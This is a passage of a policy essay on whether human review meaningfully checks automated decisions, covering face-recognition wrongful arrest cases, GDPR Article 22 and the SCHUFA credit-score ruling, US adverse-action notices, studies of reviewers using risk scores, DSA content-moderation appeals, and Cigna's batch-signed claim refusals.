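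### Two lawsuits with different results

An officer who arrests someone under a valid warrant normally has a complete defense against a claim of false arrest. To overcome it, the plaintiff must show that the officer made false statements in the warrant affidavit or left out facts, deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that this affected the finding of probable cause. The court removes the false statements, adds the omitted facts, and asks whether the corrected affidavit would still justify an arrest.

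Woodruff's lawyers pointed to three omissions in LaShauntia Oliver's affidavit: the lineup photo was eight years old, Woodruff had a tattoo, and she was eight months pregnant. Judge Judith Levy of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected all three arguments in August 2025. Another detective had chosen the photo, and nothing showed that Oliver knew how old it was. Leaving out the tattoo may have been negligent, but negligence is not enough. Oliver did not know about the pregnancy, so she could not have deliberately left it out.

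Woodruff argued that Oliver should have known about the pregnancy, which a fifteen-minute drive to Woodruff's house would have revealed. Levy answered that a court reviewing a warrant looks only within "the four corners of the affidavit", and that Woodruff had cited no applicable law requiring Oliver to investigate further when unaware of evidence of innocence.

This standard gives officers an incentive not to check, because it can penalize them for hiding the result of a check but gives much less help to someone whose case they never checked. If the allegations are true, O'Connell looked for Dillon's vehicles and then withheld the result, so Dillon can argue that the affidavit was misleading. An officer who never requested the data would have had nothing to withhold.

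The ACLU, as an outside party, had made a different argument, that the face search had tainted the lineup. Woodruff's side said on the record that it was not adopting this argument. American courts usually decide only the issues the parties raise, so Levy left the question open, although she suggested the ACLU's points were compelling. In a footnote, she added that Oliver would probably have had qualified immunity anyway. This doctrine protects officials from paying damages unless the law gave them fair warning that their conduct was unconstitutional, which usually requires an earlier case with similar facts.

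Fifteen months later, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled the other way in *Osorio v. Kilmer*. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the check. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, alleging that Kilmer relied solely on a face match, contrary to department policy. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

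As ID Tech reports, Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He saw good reason to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he settled on Osorio. He also denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage.

| | *Woodruff v. Oliver* | *Osorio v. Kilmer* |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the plaintiff was the suspect | A face match and a lineup based on it | A face match alone, according to Osorio |
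| Stage of the lawsuit | After both sides had gathered evidence | Early, when a judge generally assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true |
| Face recognition argument | Made by the ACLU but not by Woodruff | Central to the lawsuit |
| Qualified immunity | Likely, according to a footnote | Refused for now |
| Result | The officer won | The lawsuit continues |

The rulings do not contradict each other, because the two judges had different evidence and arguments before them. Neither judge decided whether a match and a lineup based on that match are enough for an arrest. Meredith's wording covers an "uncorroborated" conclusion, and an officer who had held a lineup would say his was corroborated. If a bank employee had picked Osorio from six photos, Kilmer would have had an easier case to defend, even if the employee had only responded to the same resemblance as the software.

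A police department that wanted to do the least needed to comply with *Osorio* could therefore tell its detectives to hold a lineup after every match. Cases that would have had no check would then have a contaminated one. The lineups might prevent a few wrongful arrests, since some witnesses would reject the suspect, but they would make the remaining mistakes harder for a judge to recognize.

Qualified immunity makes the open question harder to settle. A plaintiff usually needs an earlier ruling on similar facts, and a court that dismisses a case without deciding whether the lineup was tainted does not provide one. *Osorio* may help people whom police arrest on a match alone. Michigan and Kentucky are in the same federal appeals circuit, and Levy's footnote quotes a decision that lets judges consider rulings from within the circuit when deciding whether the law was clear. *Osorio* is less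 help to someone in Woodruff's position. Other trial judges don't have to follow either ruling, but Kilmer can generally appeal a denial of immunity before trial, and the appeals court's decision would bind those judges.

### Removing the match from the evidence

A Minnesota judge took a more direct approach in a criminal case, *State v. Archambault*. In 2020 a man stole a television from a clinic in Saint Paul. Police shared screenshots from the surveillance video with other agencies and the public. An analyst ran one through face recognition software, compared the resulting 20 booking photos by eye, and named Gerald Archambault as a possible match. Someone also gave police a tip naming him.

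In his 2024 order, which the ACLU attached to its brief in the Tolbert case, Judge Andrew Gordon found that neither the software nor the process used to pick a lead from its results was reliably accurate. He barred the face recognition evidence but let the prosecution continue, because the independent tip was enough for probable cause. If the tipster knew Archambault and recognized him in the published screenshots, the software's mistakes could not have influenced the tip.

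Gordon's approach was to set aside the face match and ask whether the remaining evidence was enough. This works when the remaining evidence is independent of the match. In Woodruff's case, the remaining evidence would include the victim's identification. He had picked her photo and said he was sure, which would ordinarily be strong support for a warrant. But he saw her photo only because of the match. To determine what the police would have had without the software, a court must also set aside the evidence that the software led them to create.

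The same reasoning would not require a court to discard everything the police found after a match. A face search can make a witness more likely to pick the wrong man. The search also led police to Tolbert's parole address, but it had no effect on whether he lived in that building.

### Useful leads and user error

Police generally defend face recognition as a source of leads. Suburban police chiefs in the Cleveland area say it can cut an investigation from weeks or months to minutes, according to Hoodline. The Tolbert investigation shows why detectives value it. They had video of a killing but no name until they ran a face recognition search.

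On this view, a wrongful arrest is the fault of an officer who ignored the warning that came with the lead. The Jacksonville sheriff's office ran the search that matched Dillon. According to the ACLU of Florida, the sheriff, T.K. Waters, said of officers who offer a face match as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office."

The arrest may have been partly a user error. If Dillon's account is correct, O'Connell had enough evidence to see that the match was doubtful, and better software would not have made him disclose the plate data. But calling it only a user error leaves out Dillon's allegation that the sergeant sent O'Connell a name and a score of 93% without telling him how many other candidates the search had returned, how they had scored or how poor the photos were.

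The policy in Jacksonville Beach did not help much either. It called matches "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to act on the department's own determination of identity, "not solely" on the search results, but it did not explain how to make that determination. Dillon's lawyers argue that an officer could reasonably have thought a lineup was enough. If so, O'Connell could have made the mistake while following the policy.

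After the case failed, the Jacksonville Beach police said the decision to go ahead with a warrant belonged solely to the State Attorney's Office. But prosecutors, like judges, cannot weigh evidence that an officer has kept out of the file.

Detroit changed its rules after its wrongful arrests. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan notes that police there can no longer seek an arrest warrant based on a face match and a lineup identification without additional independent evidence. Detroit's police chief had acknowledged in 2023 that putting a lookalike in a lineup can taint it. Levy did not rule on the combination of a face match and a lineup identification, but an officer who relied on it alone would now be breaking a clear rule.

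### Searches without a count

Fifteen known wrongful arrests are very few compared with the number of searches. The ACLU of Florida says Florida's shared database, which produced Dillon's name, is searched more than 8,000 times a month. Hoodline reports that the Fusion Center in northeast Ohio ran 975 searches in roughly six months for about 158 police departments. Middleburg Heights, a Cleveland suburb of about 15,000 people, logged 1,377 searches in 2025, or about one for every 11 residents. One search in a shoplifting case produced 284 leads.

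None of these figures comes with a count of arrests, so nobody can say how risky it is to arrest someone after a match. Suppose 10,000 searches led to 500 arrests, 25 of them wrongful. One arrest in 20 would have been wrongful, even though only one search in 400 led to a wrongful arrest.

The count of known wrongful arrests is almost certainly too low. The Legal Aid Society, which represents defendants in New York City, told The Chief that it had seen seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in five years. Of the cases that Dillon's lawyers describe individually, only one is from New York, and none is Osorio's.

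Many defendants may never learn that police used face recognition, because they have little chance of discovering it unless they receive the search results. In 2024 The Washington Post obtained records of more than 1,000 investigations involving the software, from departments in 15 states, and found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about it. Tolbert could challenge his warrant because prosecutors eventually gave his lawyers the search results. Brian Fallon, one of those lawyers, recalls in News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology* that he found the disclaimer only then.

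Official audits can fill some of these gaps if the police keep adequate records. On November 17, 2026, New York City's Department of Investigation published a review of how the city's police use face recognition. According to The Chief, the review found that the police largely complied with a city law requiring them to publish their policies on surveillance technology, but it also found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. Auditors need records of individual cases to find out whether officers follow the published policies.

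To estimate how often police skip the check, an auditor would need the number of searches, the arrests that followed, and the other evidence police had at the time of each arrest. To find contaminated checks, the auditor would also need to know how police obtained that evidence and whether each witness had seen the suspect's photo only because of the search. Some of this information may no longer exist. In the Minnesota case, the analyst did not keep the search results, so nobody could later see whether another man on the list looked just as much like the burglar.

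## Credit scores and the meaning of "solely automated"

Detroit police now need independent evidence, beyond a face match and a lineup, before they seek an arrest warrant. Banks in the European Union work under a looser rule, the "not solely" rule in Article 22 of the GDPR. Its effect depends largely on what a loan officer has to do before a refusal stops being "solely" automated.

### Article 22 applied to a loan

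Suppose someone applies for a €5,000 loan on a bank's website and software refuses it within seconds. Article 22 covers the refusal because it meets all three of the article's conditions. First, it is a decision, a term the regulation leaves undefined. Second, it rests solely on automated processing. Such processing includes profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's finances, health or behavior. Third, it has legal effects on the applicant or affects her "similarly significantly".

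The bank may still automate the refusal if it can show that the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorizes the decision, or if the applicant explicitly consents. Consent is a doubtful basis in lending because an applicant who cannot get a loan without agreeing has not agreed freely.

A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant have a person intervene, give her side and contest the result. Other articles of the GDPR entitle her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". She can therefore request human review after a refusal, but the bank does not have to carry it out beforehand.

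A second bank could use the same software but have an employee click "confirm" on each refusal. If the click counts as human involvement, the decision is no longer solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. The bank then needs no exception, and its applicants lose the right to have someone reconsider the refusal. They would be worse off than the first bank's applicants, even though the software made every decision at both.

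European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in guidelines revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, human involvement has to be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer needs the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's results without actually influencing them, the authorities still treat the decisions as solely automated.

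This reading of the law is sensible, but a bank can document authority and competence without showing that anyone used them. A job description can give a loan officer the power to reverse refusals, and a training certificate can show that she knows how to read an application. She could still confirm all 200 refusals in her queue in one morning. It is harder to establish whether she had any actual influence, and her override rate alone is not enough to show it.

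### The SCHUFA case

The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about a German credit agency called SCHUFA. *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* (Noguera, 2024) reproduces the judgment with a commentary. SCHUFA predicts how likely people are to meet their payment commitments by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. It supplies the resulting scores to banks and other businesses, but does not lend money itself.

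A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score, which *To Score Is to Decide* (Genicot, 2023) gives as 85.96%, and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, calling these trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

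OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in 2020, and she appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court saw a problem with SCHUFA's argument. If only the lender made a decision, only the lender had to explain the logic behind it, but the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but it would have no duty to explain the calculation. The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

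The Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score could itself be a solely automated decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which satisfied the condition about automated processing. For the third condition, a significant effect, the Court of Justice relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused consumers' loan requests "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. It said the score played a "determining role" in those circumstances.

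Under the ruling, an agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score and another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to start, carry out or end a contract. Such scoring is unlawful unless an exception applies. The court left it to the Wiesbaden judges to determine whether German law provided one, and noted that those judges had serious doubts. The German provision regulated the use of credit scores but not their calculation.

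### Influence rather than presence

The court treated the credit score itself as the decision, even though a loan officer might consider the application afterwards. No person calculates the score, so the bank cannot make the decision less automated by adding a signature later. Noguera's commentary says that a bank employee made the final decision to refuse OQ, which would make the ruling more striking. The judgment doesn't mention such an employee, and its reasoning would be the same with or without one.

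The court's test is considerably better than asking whether a human was present, because it addresses how much the outcome depends on the AI, which is what a corroboration rule is supposed to control. Under this test, a court could treat a bank whose reviewer nearly always copies the score much like a bank with no reviewer.

A high refusal rate among people with low scores does not prove that the score caused the refusals. A loan officer who never saw the score might refuse most of the same people, because the missed payments that lowered their scores are also in their files. The Court of Justice did not have to decide whether the score caused the refusals, because the Wiesbaden court's question assumed that lenders drew strongly on it.

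A regulator could separate them by looking at applicants close to a cutoff. Suppose, with assumed numbers, that two lenders buy the same score, which runs from 0 to 1,000, and that both refuse 97% of applicants who score below 300. Their approval rates near the middle of the scale look like this:

| Score | Lender A approves | Lender B approves |
|---|---|---|
| 480–489 | 2% | 38% |
| 490–499 | 3% | 41% |
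| 500–509 | 78% | 44% |
| 510–519 | 80% | 47% |

An applicant with 499 points poses almost the same risk as one with 500, and their files probably look much the same. At Lender A, the approval rate jumps from 3% to 78% at the 500-point cutoff, so the score must determine the outcome in most of these cases, even if officers sign the decisions. Lender B shows no such jump. Yet both lenders could truthfully report that they refuse applicants with very low scores "in almost all cases".

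Lender B's officers might still be anchoring on the score, becoming slightly more favorable with each extra point. The comparison would not reveal this, because anchoring would produce a smooth rise rather than a jump. Detecting it would require knowing what the officers thought before they saw the score.

The ruling also leaves open how strongly a lender must draw on a score. A score might decide nine in ten refusals at one bank and half at another, and the judgment sets no threshold. Genicot points out that the same score could count as a decision at a bank that uses it as the sole criterion but not at one that treats it as one factor among several. The agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it knows how a future customer will use the score. He suggests treating all credit agency scores as decisions, which would be simpler but would also cover scores that lenders barely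 consult.

Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, object to the ruling's factual premise. In their experience as lawyers, credit agencies typically tell lenders in their contracts not to base a decision solely on the score. Such terms are weak evidence of what lenders do. The St. Louis police also had a policy against relying solely on a face match, but it did not protect Christopher Gatlin. Boardman and Lölfing are more convincing when they warn against applying the ruling to every AI system that assists with decisions, since it concerns cases where the output carries heavy weight and affects people significantly.

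The ruling's effect on a bank that calculates its own scores is also less clear. The court was worried that, with three parties involved, neither company would have to explain the score to the applicant. A bank with its own model has all the information, so this argument is weaker. The argument about influence applies equally well, but the court has not said whether it would be enough by itself.

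### What changed after the ruling

On the day of the judgment, SCHUFA said that most of its customers had described its scores as important but not usually the only deciding factor. This does not establish that the ruling is irrelevant, because a bank can draw strongly on a score, which is the ruling's test, while also considering income and employment. But it does show how a company might respond to the ruling by collecting assurances from customers rather than data on their decisions.

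In February 2024, the German government proposed a law that would have barred scoring companies from using certain data, including addresses, information from social networks and payments in and out of bank accounts. The bill lapsed after the governing coalition collapsed that November. Its restrictions might have made scores fairer or less intrusive, but they would not have made loan officers judge more independently of the scores.

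The Court of Justice strengthened the applicant's position in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit too weak. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to an authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

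Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The test therefore depends partly on the output's influence, much as in the SCHUFA ruling, and the Act puts into statute what the European authorities had said only in guidelines. Ministers can make further regulations about what counts as meaningful.

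The same act also makes it easier to automate decisions. A British lender can generally automate a refusal without showing that it fits a narrow exception, though stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. The lender must tell the applicant about the decision and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Lenders therefore have less reason to hire someone just to click "confirm", but applicants get a human check only if they ask for one.

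That could leave most mistakes uncorrected. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 50 people, one in five asks for a review, and the reviewer corrects half of the errors she sees. She would correct five refusals, and 45 would stand. A person who reviewed every case before the refusal could correct many more, but she would have to catch more than 10% of the errors to do any better.

The EU is considering a smaller change. In November 2025 the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) that would amend the GDPR and several other laws. As the law firm Arendt explains in *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, the proposal would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if it could have reached the decision in another way. A bank, for example, would not have to prove that human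 loan officers could not make the decision.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would also turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The EU's data protection authorities also wanted to keep the prohibition, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. The change matters because a bank must currently comply with Article 22 even if no applicant invokes it, as the Court of Justice confirmed in the SCHUFA case.

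Member state governments moved toward a compromise in the Council of the EU, where they negotiate legislation. An April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), explains that the revised text kept the prohibition but used an explanatory recital to ease the test for contracts. The recital in a May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), states that a company may automate a decision even if a human could make it. It adds that if several automated methods would work equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive one.

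The Council agreed on its negotiating position for the whole package on October 21, 2026. Nothing has become law yet, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

With the easier test for contracts, some banks that now use a nominal reviewer to avoid Article 22 might automate openly instead. Their applicants would then gain the right to human intervention. But neither the Commission's wording nor the Council's May recital specifies how much a reviewer must contribute before a decision is no longer solely automated.

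### Reasons instead of a reviewer

American credit law does not require a human reviewer. A lender may let software refuse an application, which lawyers call an adverse action, but it must give the applicant an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, the lender must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

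The regulation's official commentary has a useful rule for lenders that combine software with human judgment. The lender's reasons for refusing an application must come from the stage at which it failed. If the software rejected it, the lender must name factors that the software scored. If a loan officer refused it after it passed the software, the lender must give reasons that the officer considered. A lender that follows the rule cannot have an officer write a more comfortable explanation for a refusal that the score had already determined.

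Genicot notes that the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires credit agencies to disclose to consumers their credit scores and the key factors that lowered them, regardless of how a lender might use the scores. Consumers can dispute errors in their credit reports, and the agency generally has to investigate.

These rules give the applicant a chance to check the score against information that neither the software nor the lender has. If a notice lists a missed car payment and she has never owned a car, she knows that the agency has probably mixed up her file with someone else's. Her bank statements are independent evidence, because the agency's mistake does not change them. A loan officer who sees only the credit report can't make this comparison and may consider the missed payment a good reason to refuse the loan.

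Checks of this kind find real errors. In a Federal Trade Commission study published in 2013, 1,001 Americans reviewed their credit reports with researchers' help. About one in four found an error that might affect their scores, and about 5% had errors serious enough that they could have had to pay more for a loan. Participants had more help than an ordinary applicant, who may not read the notice or know how to dispute an entry.

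Applicants are much less able to catch mistakes in the model itself. Suppose the software rates everyone who recently changed jobs as a high risk, including a surgeon who moved to a better-paid post. The notice may accurately list "length of employment" as the reason, and every entry in her file may be correct. She can see that the reason makes little sense in her case, but the adverse-action rules do not require anyone at the bank to reconsider. A European applicant with a right to human intervention could explain this to someone, though that person would still have to be willing to depart from the score.

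### What reviewers do with a risk score

The legal tests concern how much influence a reviewer has, but one with plenty of influence may still use it badly. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested how people combine their judgment with an algorithm's in two settings, lending and pretrial release. Participants recruited online predicted whether borrowers would default or whether defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. The researchers varied how they presented the algorithm's prediction.

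Some presentations improved the participants' accuracy, but in all of them people were poor judges of both their own accuracy and the algorithm's. They also did not rely on the algorithm more when it did well and less when it did badly. A bank could give such a reviewer full authority to reverse refusals, but that authority would not help her tell which ones to reverse.

Green and Chen ran another experiment in 2021, with 2,140 participants, to test whether a risk score changes more than people's predictions. Participants decided whether to release defendants and whether to approve government loans for home improvements. A government might accept a fairly high risk of default on such loans to help people repair their homes. Seeing the risk assessment made participants' predictions more accurate, but it also made them more cautious about lending at a given level of risk, which reduced government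 aid by 8.3%. In the pretrial setting, participants became more sensitive to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%.

Lawmakers often want a human reviewer because she can weigh things that a prediction leaves out, such as an applicant's need. These results suggest that the prediction can change how she weighs them. The participants were laypeople whose decisions didn't affect real borrowers or defendants, so professionals might behave differently.

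The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated by gender, and others from one designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system. If reviewers accept both systems' advice at the same rate, their acceptance provides no evidence about which system is fair.

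It may be unreasonable to expect someone who reads one file at a time to notice discrimination, which often appears only as a pattern across decisions. Refusing a loan to a woman with a modest income can look reasonable until someone sees that the bank approved 50 men with the same income. A bank would probably detect this sooner by analyzing its decisions together than by telling each loan officer to watch for bias.

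When participants used the fair system, their decisions were less biased by gender but still affected by their individual prejudices. In interviews afterward, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that people need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

### When a loan officer knows something the model does not

Loan officers are most useful when they have information the model lacks. Suppose a model rejects 100 small businesses, of which 60 would in fact repay. The bank earns €1,000 on each repaid loan and loses €5,000 on each default, so lending to the whole group would lose money. A loan officer knows that 20 of the businesses have just signed large orders that don't appear in last year's accounts. Of these 20, 18 would repay. If she approves all 20, the bank earns €18,000 and loses €10,000, a gain of €8,000. If she approves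 20 of the 100 at random because she feels the model is too strict, she can expect 12 to repay and eight to default, a loss of €28,000.

The numbers are invented, but field studies have found that human judgment can add information. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) ran a randomized experiment with companies that used an AI-based model to decide how much credit to give their business customers. Some companies got a slider that let them adjust the model's recommendation, and the results supported giving them this discretion.

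Iyer and colleagues (2016) studied amateur lenders in an online lending market in the United States. The lenders could see a borrower's broad credit category, other financial details and anything the borrower had written about himself, but not his exact credit score. Their judgments predicted default 45% more accurately than the exact score did. The lenders could not have been copying the score, since they never saw it, though this also means they were not overriding a model.

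A second person can also help by having different incentives. Tobias Berg (2015) examined about 75,000 mortgage applications at a large German bank. Applications on the riskier side of a cutoff needed approval from a risk manager as well as a loan officer. By comparing applications close to the cutoff, Berg estimated that involving a risk manager reduced defaults by more than half. The study shows that a second review can make a large difference when the reviewer has a reason to say no. It cannot show how well a risk manager would check software, because the first opinion came from a loan officer rather than an AI.

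Loan officers sometimes use their discretion to adjust ratings without adding information. Brown and colleagues (2012) studied small-business lending at nine Swiss banks that used the same rating model. When a change in a client's financial figures moved the rating, the loan officer reversed the change about one time in five. These adjustments did little to predict how the loans would perform. The researchers concluded that officers were largely protecting clients from swings in their borrowing conditions. That may be good for a long business relationship, but it is not much of a check on the model.

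These Swiss loan officers often used their authority to change ratings, so the ratings were not solely automated. The changes added little evidence about which clients would repay, but a regulator who looked only at the officers' influence would still be impressed.

In some kinds of lending, people may do worse than software. In a randomized experiment on American car loans, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams found that loans underwritten by software earned 10.2% more profit than those underwritten by people and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The experiment only compared the two, so it does not rule out that an underwriter could improve on the software's decisions in the few cases where she had information it lacked.

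## Time, volume and incentives in reviewing removed posts and refused insurance claims

People who review removed posts or refused insurance claims often have only seconds for each case, whereas a loan officer usually has time to read an application and can phone the customer if something looks odd. Some reviewers never see the evidence, and some lose pay if they work slowly. They still carry out a review, which may be all that the rule requires.

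### Complaints about removed posts

The EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms remove posts automatically and guarantees a human check only if a user complains. Article 20(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires qualified staff to oversee decisions on users' complaints and bars platforms from making them "solely on the basis of automated means".

TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and software handled 94.1% of those removals without human review, according to Social Media Today. The company had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

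Platforms also receive many complaints. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* tabulates the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, when TikTok handled 15.4 million complaints. Divided among its roughly 3,700 EU moderators, that is about 33 complaints each per working day, which would have allowed more than ten minutes per complaint if they had done nothing else. TikTok could probably review every complaint properly if it made this a priority, but the published figures don't show how many moderators handle complaints or how long they take.

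An outsider would struggle to establish which moderation decisions software made alone. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the reports of eight large platforms with a public database in which platforms must record each moderation action. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports, yet marked none of their 237 million database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its entries as manual but had supposedly handled practically all of them on the day the content appeared, a combination the researchers call implausible.

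These records concern the original actions rather than complaints, but nobody can enforce Article 20(6)'s ban on solely automated complaint decisions until "solely automated" has a consistent meaning. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a parliamentary question, asks the European Commission how it reviews and enforces the ban.

### What a reversal rate shows

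The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally. In the second half of 2025, the reversal rate was 39.1% among platforms that disclosed outcomes, according to Maynard. TikTok reversed 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes.

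People are more likely to complain about a removal they think is unfair, so a reversal rate of 46% does not mean that 46% of removals are wrong. Suppose that a platform removes 10,000 posts, 500 of them wrongly. Complaints come from 200 users whose posts it removed wrongly and 200 whose posts it removed correctly. Reviewers restore 160 of the wrongly removed posts and 20 of the others. They have reversed 180 of the 400 removals they reviewed, or 45%, although only 5% of all removals were wrong. The other 300 users whose posts were wrongly removed never complain.

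Reviewers who aren't reading the posts could produce the same rate. If they restored 45% of the 400 posts at random, they would also reverse 180 decisions, but only about 90 of those decisions would have been mistakes. A low reversal rate is as ambiguous as a low override rate, and YouTube may also receive an unusual number of hopeless complaints, since it suspended about 1.5 million users for manifestly unfounded ones in those six months.

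TikTok also reports that its automated moderation has a precision of 97.6%, meaning that 2.4% of the items it acts against break no rules. According to Trujillo and colleagues, TikTok took about 259 million actions on its own initiative in the second half of 2025. If 2.4% of them were mistakes, there would be 6.2 million mistakes, fewer than the 7.1 million decisions that TikTok reversed after complaints, so the two figures can't both measure the same error rate. Some complaints may have concerned older decisions or posts that other users had reported, and reviewers may apply the rules more leniently the second time.

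A judgment from outside the company should be more informative. Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute to a certified independent body, whose decision does not bind the platform. The available figures vary widely.

| Decisions by outside bodies | Number | Against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, first half of 2025 | Over 1,800 reviewed | 52% of closed cases |
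| Disputes about all very large platforms, second half of 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026, all decisions | 10,285 | 88% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, same period, only where it saw the content | 2,907 | 59% |

The last two rows, from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), suggest why the second figure is so high. The centre asks the platform for the disputed content and may decide for the user by default if nothing arrives within 30 days. Defaults made up 72% of its decisions and were especially common in disputes over suspended accounts, which it began accepting in June 2025. It received more than 5,000 such eligible disputes but had reviewed the content in fewer than 150 by the end of March 2026.

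When a platform defaults, it has failed to send the evidence, but its original decision may still have been right. Maynard wonders whether platforms lose so often because only strong cases get this far or because platforms are too generous when they review their own decisions. Defaults may explain much of the high loss rate.

When the Appeals Centre Europe team saw the removed content, it disagreed with the platform 52% of the time. In one case, Facebook had removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude even though he or she had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules require. The team needed no new facts to see the mistake, and Meta restored the photo. But the 52% covers only cases that users disputed, and users don't have to complain to the platform first, so it doesn't measure how many mistakes the platforms' own complaint reviewers missed.

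### Fifteen seconds a video

Reviewers need new facts to judge some posts. For example, a user who quotes a racist insult to condemn it may look like someone using it, and an explanation could settle the matter. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals process does not let users explain themselves or provide evidence. Meta denies breaking the law, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. If the Commission is right, a reviewer at Meta has to judge the post without the user's explanation or evidence, just as the software did.

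Moderators often have very little time as well. For *To let content be or not be*, Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 moderators in India who reviewed posts from several continents. The moderators typically had to get through about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every 19 seconds. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) describes how this pressure led moderators to pick cases they could settle quickly and leave the complicated ones. They also relied on tools that remove flagged words automatically, because this was faster than judging the posts themselves.

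On some platforms, it took two steps to remove a post and four to make it less visible, which also made moderators more likely to remove it. NRI Affairs quotes one moderator who told the researchers that he or she "would never recommend de-ranking content as it would take time".

Pay can add to the pressure to work fast. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2022) spoke to a TikTok moderator in Colombia who had a target of 900 videos a day and about 15 seconds to view each. Meeting his targets for speed, timekeeping and accuracy could add a quarter to his basic salary, but he rarely earned the full bonus. Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling* summarizes a report in which workers in Colombia and Kenya described having 7 to 12 seconds per case. Bonuses could make up to 70% of a moderator's pay.

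Most of these accounts come from a few workers outside Europe, and none is specifically about complaints under the Digital Services Act. Conditions in Europe may be better, but the union for TikTok's moderators in Berlin said they reviewed up to 1,000 videos a day, according to a Guardian article copied on News Sniffer, *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI*. A platform could review complaints at the same pace and still say that qualified staff had supervised the decisions.

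### Insurance refusals signed in batches

Health insurers in many American states must have a doctor review a claim before refusing it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 through a system called PXDX. Company documents showed that the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim.

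PXDX is a simple algorithm that compares the patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments Cigna accepts for it, and flags claims that don't match. According to former employees, a doctor then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 refusals.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 70 doctors over the two months. According to the company's spreadsheet, one doctor refused 121,000 claims in that period, too many to have read more than a small share of the files.

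Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. It also denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to explain further.

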